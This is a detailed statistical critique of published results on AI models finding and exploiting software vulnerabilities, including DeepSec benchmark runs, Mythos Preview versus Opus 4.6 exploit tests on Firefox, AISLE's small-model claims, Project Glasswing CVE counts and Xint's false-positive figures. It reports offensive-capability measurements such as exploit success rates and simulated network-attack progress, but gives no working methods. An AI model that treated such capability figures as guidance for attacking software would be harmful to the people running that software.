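GLM-5.3 found the most bugs, 160 of the 265 (60.4 percent) across its two runs. The published counts for each run also allow a capture-recapture estimate from each model's two runs.

| Model | First run | Second run | In both | Distinct bugs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 137 |
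| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 111 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 |

GLM-5.3's estimate of about 180 bugs is the highest of the 24 configurations, but even the upper end of its 95 percent range, about 190, is well below the 265 known bugs. All 24 estimates are therefore far too low.

The method can be very misleading. Gemma-4-31B's two runs together found less than 9 percent of the known bugs, but the formula implies that they found everything, because the second run found all 19 bugs from the first and four more. Their Jaccard overlap of 0.83 was also the highest in the study.

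Combining models helps, though it is hard to say by how much. Of all the bugs, 38 (14.3 percent) were each found by only one model. But each model ran just twice, and other models might have found some of these bugs with more runs. In *The History Is the Detector*, ten runs of GPT-5 mini covered nearly everything that stronger models flagged.

Dividing the 38 bugs by the 24 models suggests that two runs of another similar model would add only one or two new bugs. The search was probably near the limit of what this harness could find with models like these.

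But Conduit probably contains more than 265 vulnerabilities. The self-review audit and the harness experiment, described below, found another 65 confirmed bugs that none of the 48 runs had reported and kept, though some may be correctness bugs rather than vulnerabilities. DeepSec's first scan may also have excluded vulnerable files before any model saw them. Snyk's *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* tested DeepSec on 30 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript applications, and the scan selected no relevant file for 7 of them.

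This kind of loss can be much larger. When *The History Is the Detector* tested its own harness on an old version of the image library Pillow, 16 of 21 vulnerabilities that later became public never reached the model. Ten runs found four of the other five.

### What the models threw away

Galea Curmi and Wilde checked the reports that models had discarded during self-review in 24 of the runs, two from each of 12 models. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. Later review found that 680 of these were real, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain, so more than half of the rejections were wrong.

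The loss was smaller than this suggests, because a model often rejected one report of a bug and kept another. With duplicates removed, the runs kept 3,979 valid bugs and lost 455, or about 10 percent. These totals count a bug once for each run that reported it. They appear to include correctness bugs, because the number kept is almost the same as the 12 models' combined totals for both kinds.

Some models lost far more of their valid bugs than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same false-report rate, 5.5 and 5.9 percent, but DeepSeek kept only 77 percent of the valid bugs it had found, while Sol kept 98 percent. Much of DeepSeek's apparent precision came with a loss of real bugs, which the false-report rate doesn't measure.

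Self-review may still be worthwhile for a team with little time, because reading all the rejected reports would mean checking about 2.7 of them for each lost bug recovered. A team that can test reports automatically might do better to test the rejected ones too.

### Three levels of harness

In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde used four models of different strength and gave the agent three levels of input during the Process stage. The minimal prompt asked for a security review in a few sentences. The engineered prompt, DeepSec's standard one, added a severity scale, a table of about 27 vulnerability types, and advice on false positives and on ways around login checks. The third level combined the engineered prompt with a description of the program's structure, which listed which functions call which, where an attacker's input can enter, and which operations could be dangerous. These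 facts came from CodeQL, the code-search program that Gross also used.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt plus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

Each entry is the average number of valid security bugs per run. For its main result, the study instead weights each bug by severity, from 2 points for low to 5 for critical, and compares the minimal prompt (the first level) with the full harness (the third). By this measure, the full harness improved on the minimal prompt by 86 percent for Gemma, 36 percent for GLM-5.1, 20 percent for Composer and 2 percent for GPT-5.5. The size of the gain depended on the model, which is an interaction in the terms of a two-by-two design, and the weakest model had the largest percentage gain.

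The comparison changes the prompt as well as the program structure, so those gains can't be credited to the structure. The engineered prompt alone found more bugs than the minimal one with all four models, and more than doubled GLM-5.1's total. Adding the program structure to that prompt helped only Gemma, the smallest model, and the other three found fewer bugs.

GLM-5.1's drop from 71.5 bugs to 42 may have a cause other than the extra information. Galea Curmi and Wilde took the results for the engineered prompt from their main benchmark, where a GLM-5.1 run cost $70.80, compared with $24.10 for a run with program structure. Composer's costs were $19.90 and $5.10. Adding text to a prompt seems unlikely to cut the cost by two thirds or more, so the benchmark runs probably did more work for some other reason. GPT-5.5 and Gemma had similar costs at the two levels, which makes their results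 easier to trust.

The two repetitions also gave different results. Going from the minimal prompt to the full harness reduced GLM-5.1's count from 36 to 29 in the first run and raised it from 25 to 55 in the second. For GPT-5.5, the paper's text gives changes of −17 and +5, but its table of individual runs gives −10 and +10, which is consistent with the reported average change of zero. Gemma's count rose both times, from 16 to 26 and from 10 to 25.

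With the full harness instead of the minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 found an average of 11.5 more valid bugs per run but also produced about 13 more false reports. Its false-report rate rose from 13.3 to 29.4 percent. GPT-5.5 found no more bugs with the full harness, but its false-report rate fell from 10.0 to 5.3 percent, so its users would have fewer false reports to check.

All of these results come from one codebase, which suits DeepSec unusually well, since Vercel says the tool works best on applications and services. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore repeated part of the experiment on 21 known flaws in C and C++ projects from the CyberGym benchmark, giving each model the vulnerable file. Each of the four models found one or two more flaws with program structure than with the base harness. Gains this small could easily be luck, although all four models improved. The flaws were also public, so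 the models may have already known some of them.

### Recalculating the cost per valid bug

GLM-5.3's published cost of $0.87 per bug is the total cost of its two runs, about $211, divided by 127 + 115 = 242 bugs. But the 242 counts 82 bugs twice because they appear in both runs. Dividing by the 160 distinct bugs gives $1.32 per bug.

The same correction works for any pair of runs. The two counts add up to the number of distinct bugs multiplied by 1 + J, where J is the Jaccard overlap, so

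cost per distinct bug = published cost × (1 + J).

For GLM-5.3, the cost per distinct bug is $0.87 × 1.51, or about $1.31. The correction raises costs by 35 to 83 percent, with the largest increases for models whose runs most often found the same bugs. The published figures are $1.25 for GPT-5.5 and $1.34 for Claude Opus 5, but both cost about $1.95 per distinct bug because GPT-5.5's runs overlapped more.

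The published figure is still right for someone who plans only one run. A single GLM-5.3 run costs about $105 and finds 121 bugs on average, or $0.87 per bug. A second run costs another $105 but adds only 39 new bugs, or $2.70 per new bug.

Small differences in cost may also come from how the testers paid. Some figures are actual charges from a service that resells access to many models. Others are estimates of what the tokens used under a subscription would have cost through an API. GLM-5.3-Flash was free during the test, so its $0.05 is an estimate from later list prices. The paper's text gives DeepSeek V4 Flash's $0.10 as the lowest cost actually paid, but its table lists Gemma at $0.01.

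These figures exclude the cost of matching reports, reviewing them independently and running the proofs. Models did much of that work here, but the study doesn't report what that cost. If a person instead spent 20 minutes on each finding at $100 an hour, as in the estimate for the o3 experiment, the cost per valid bug in a single run would range from about $36 to $51 across the 24 configurations, whereas the published costs differ by a factor of 290. Gemma, the cheapest model at a cent per bug, would then cost about $42 per bug, compared with $37 for GPT-5.5, because more of its findings were false.

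## Judging published claims about models that find bugs

Galea Curmi and Wilde published the counts from every run, so readers could recalculate their results. Company announcements usually give less data. The five claims below are all based on real findings, but each headline leaves out a number that changes its meaning.

### Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues tested how well two Anthropic models could write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview wrote 181. Their post omits the number of attempts Mythos Preview made, so readers can't calculate that model's success rate.

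According to its system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4 percent of 250 runs. Anthropic sorted the available crashes into 50 groups and made five runs starting from each. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 67 to 78 percent. In *Firefox 147*, hugobowne reads a rate of 0.8 percent for Opus 4.6 from the system card's chart. That is 2 runs in 250, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so luck can't explain the gap between the two models.

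The size of the gap depends on what counts as a success. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4 percent of runs, about 90 times the rate of Opus 4.6. If partial control of the program also counts, the rates are 84.0 percent for Mythos Preview and 15.2 percent for Opus 4.6, a ratio of about 5.5. Almost all the successful runs used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes they started from. Across the whole evaluation, including a version without those two bugs, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The 72.4 percent rate is therefore good evidence of how well Mythos Preview exploits those two bugs, but it is weak evidence about browser flaws in general.

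Removing the two bugs also raised the score of a third model, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised them as promising, failed to exploit them, and neglected other bugs that it could have used.

Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes, and Anthropic supplied them to every model, so none of these results measure how well a model finds bugs. The test program also lacked Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after breaking into one part of the browser.

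Each model got the same number of runs, but the runs did not cost the same. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, several times the price of Opus 4.6. That difference hardly matters for exploits. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on the original several hundred runs with Opus 4.6, or $2,000 per working exploit. At a success rate of 72.4 percent, a Mythos Preview run would have to cost about $1,450 for each working exploit to cost as much.

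Cost matters more in a second comparison by Carlini and colleagues, in which the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. The worst crash from each run was graded on a five-tier scale.

| Worst crash in a run | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 (least severe) | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
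| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 (full control of the program) | 0 | 10 |

This test is closer to discovery because nobody gave the models a flaw to start from. Mythos Preview produced 595 minor crashes and Opus 4.6 about 260, with one run each per entry point. If each Mythos Preview run cost five times as much, the same money would have paid for five Opus 4.6 runs at every entry point. Those runs would have crashed about 1,200 entry points if all were equally likely to crash, but only about 260 if Opus 4.6 crashed the same ones every time. Mythos Preview's 595 lies between these figures, so a single run per entry point isn't enough to tell which model finds more minor crashes for the money.

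The most severe crashes are harder to attribute to the budget. If two equally good models produced ten such crashes between them, all ten would come from the same model only about once in 500 times. Opus 4.6 did not even reach tier 4 in 7,000 runs.

Tests with other limits also favour Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which supplies 898 known flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, limited to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and its results were still improving at the limit.

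Some sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes part of that disagreement to several early tests that used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, and estimated that the released version was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The evidence for a large improvement in exploitation is therefore strong.

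These are no longer Anthropic's best models, but Anthropic still reports results from the Firefox and crash tests, most recently to compare Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5. The same cautions apply to those results.

### AISLE's test of small open models

Soon after the announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a competing service. His headline result is that all eight models tested detected a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased. One of the eight was GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

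Fort gave each model the vulnerable function on its own, explained what the function does, and said that a particular length comes from the network. Each model made one attempt without tools. Mythos Preview had started from the project's source code and an instruction to find a vulnerability, although Anthropic's harness directed each run to a particular file. The result of eight out of eight therefore measures how often the models recognised a flaw when given the right function. Fort calls such results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

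The same models did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort's prompt included a hint about the arithmetic error behind it, but only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

The first version of the post also included one piece of safe code, a short Java program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection. Several small models judged it correctly, while many larger ones did not. Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, but a single program can't establish that pattern. Most of these results dated from May 2025, and Opus 4.6 judged the program correctly.

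A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the developers had fixed it. On 9 April, Fort added a test of six models on both versions of the function, with three runs each.

| Model | Runs that found the flaw in the original code | Runs that called the fixed code safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
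| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on safe code, a false-positive rate of 67 percent. If one function in 1,000 were vulnerable and the models performed as they did in this test, only about one report in 670 would be right. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a function that closely resembles a vulnerable one, but the test can't show how many fewer. GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score is weak evidence, because a model with a false-alarm rate above 50 percent could still get three answers right by chance.

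Fort responds that the models' errors show why the surrounding system matters, because a good harness would choose the code and filter out the mistakes. That is reasonable, but the claim then needs evidence from a complete search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* came closer to this by giving models the whole file and asking them to find the vulnerability. None of the models tested, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. However, Semgrep accepts the economic part of Fort's argument. A model that needs ten runs may still be worthwhile if each run costs a tenth as much, provided the false positives are manageable.

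AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a fuller test, in which a simple program feeds every file to a small model and then has weak models review each finding several times. According to clearbluejar, a researcher who repeated the experiment, AISLE reported finding the FreeBSD flaw in two of three trials with each of two models, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5.4 nano. Two out of three gives a Wilson interval of 21 to 94 percent. When clearbluejar ran the program with an open model on the whole subsystem that contains the flaw, the program at first appeared to miss it, and clearbluejar later revised the explanation. AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

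AISLE's commercial system may be much better than what these experiments tested. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three public CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle. This compares two complete systems, and AISLE's can use any model, so it doesn't show that small models are enough. With only three CVEs each, either side could also be finding bugs four times as fast as the other, and the count leaves out spending and unpublished findings.

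### The rise in reported vulnerabilities

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview so that they can secure their software. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent more in May.

The comparison doesn't control for the amount of searching. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total investment. Epoch AI argues that earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had spent as much on running them. It cites Fort's test and the scan of curl, in which Mythos Preview found little after other AI tools had checked the code.

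Fort's test only weakly supports this argument because the models didn't have to search, but the argument doesn't depend on the test. Many of the organisations may never have searched their code thoroughly with any language model, and a first search finds the easy bugs quickly. Spending is a less convincing explanation when AI tools had already searched the code heavily, because finding 3.6 times as many bugs there would probably take far more than 3.6 times the money.

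The closest thing to a direct comparison between models comes from Firefox. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. The increase is more impressive because the earlier search had already removed some of the easier bugs. But Anthropic doesn't give the spending on either search, so a larger budget could explain part of the increase. To measure how much of it came from the model, someone would have to run both models on the same version of the code with the same total spending.

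Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies more in producing fewer false positives and judging better which bugs matter. Fewer false positives are plausible, because a model that is good at writing exploits can test whether a suspected bug is real. But Opus 4.6 had little room to improve on memory errors. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs Anthropic found with it and sent to Mozilla were real, thanks to AddressSanitizer. Any advantage must therefore come mainly from flaws that a crash detector can't confirm, and the public evidence on those is mostly comments from users. For example, Cloudflare's team considers Mythos Preview's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's update gives no figure.

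The evidence that Mythos Preview prioritises bugs well has weakened. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. In the larger review reported in May, only 62.4 percent of the findings rated high or critical kept that severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that high. Mythos Preview may still judge severity better than earlier models did, but these figures include no earlier model for comparison.

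### How many Glasswing findings are confirmed

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software have a public dashboard, which shows how many findings reach each stage.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent, according to Anthropic. Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first, so the reviewed group isn't a random sample, and its rate may not apply to the other 31,590. The valid share of all candidates could be anywhere from 16 percent, if every unreviewed one is wrong, to 99 percent, if every one is right. The dashboard alone can't narrow that range.

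In the May update, Anthropic extended its review results to unreviewed findings. It multiplied the 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical by the 62.4 percent confirmation rate, which gives nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This estimate is reasonable only if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

The confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that three of the November totals, including the number reported to maintainers, were lower than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many reported findings were duplicates. Of the 5,087 findings that remained, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without outside review, so the 94.2 percent figure doesn't apply to most of what maintainers received.

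Critics have focused on the small number of patches. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic said the number was low because maintainers were overloaded, some patches appear without a public notice, and most of the reports were still within the usual 90 days allowed for a fix. The number of patches has since risen more than sixfold, which partly supports this explanation, but seven in eight reported findings still had no known patch in November. Although a patch shows that maintainers took a report seriously, the lack of one may mean only that they haven't got to it yet.

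Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, questioned the true-positive rate, then 91.4 percent, because Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence than the severity ratings. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone has already reported the bug or when an edit creates a new record, so a withdrawn finding may well be real. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202, which is a better reason for caution about the totals.

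### Xint's "less than 25 percent" false positives

Xint, an AI code scanner developed by the security company Theori, advertises a false-positive rate below 25 percent. To its credit, the company has published its method. Leano (2026) explains in *Xint's False Positive Rate* that researchers select the findings that Xint rates as moderate to high severity, then spend 15 to 20 minutes trying to reproduce each one. Any finding they can't reproduce counts as a false positive. In this report's terms, the result is a false discovery rate for the selected findings.

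| Project scanned | Findings tested | Not reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Ghostscript | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| PostgreSQL | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| All three | 65 | 13 | 20% |

The OpenSSL scan produced 411 findings, but Xint's researchers tested only the 17 rated critical, a narrower group than the stated method implies. The advertised rate leaves out the other 394, which nobody reports testing. The false discovery rate for the whole scan would be less than 1 percent if all 394 were right, 49 percent if half were wrong, and 97 percent if all were wrong.

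Leano acknowledges that false positives may be more common at lower severities but says customers mainly care about the most serious bugs. The 18 percent rate is the relevant figure for a team that will read only the 17 critical findings. It would mislead a team that planned to work through all 411 findings, or a buyer comparing it with a rate another company measured on everything its scanner reported.

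The requirement to reproduce each bug, by contrast, may make Xint look worse than it is, because some real flaws are hard to trigger and every failure to reproduce one counts as a false positive. Leano argues that a false positive rate of zero would be a bad goal, since a scanner could reach it by discarding real bugs that it couldn't reproduce. Xint's 20 percent is not comparable to the 5.8 percent of reviewed Glasswing findings that proved invalid, because Anthropic's reviewers apply the broader definition described earlier.

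Even for the selected findings, the evidence for "less than 25 percent" is weak. Thirteen failures in 65 tests give a 95 percent Wilson interval of 12 to 31 percent, which includes values above 25 percent. The company's own researchers also did the checking. The scans may not be typical, since the PostgreSQL scan contributed to a winning competition entry.

Checking all 411 OpenSSL findings would take 100 to 140 hours at Xint's stated pace, which may be why nobody has reported doing it. Testing a random sample of 40 of the remaining 394 would take 10 to 13 hours and estimate their false discovery rate to within about 15 percentage points. Xint could then publish one rate for the critical findings and another for the whole scan.
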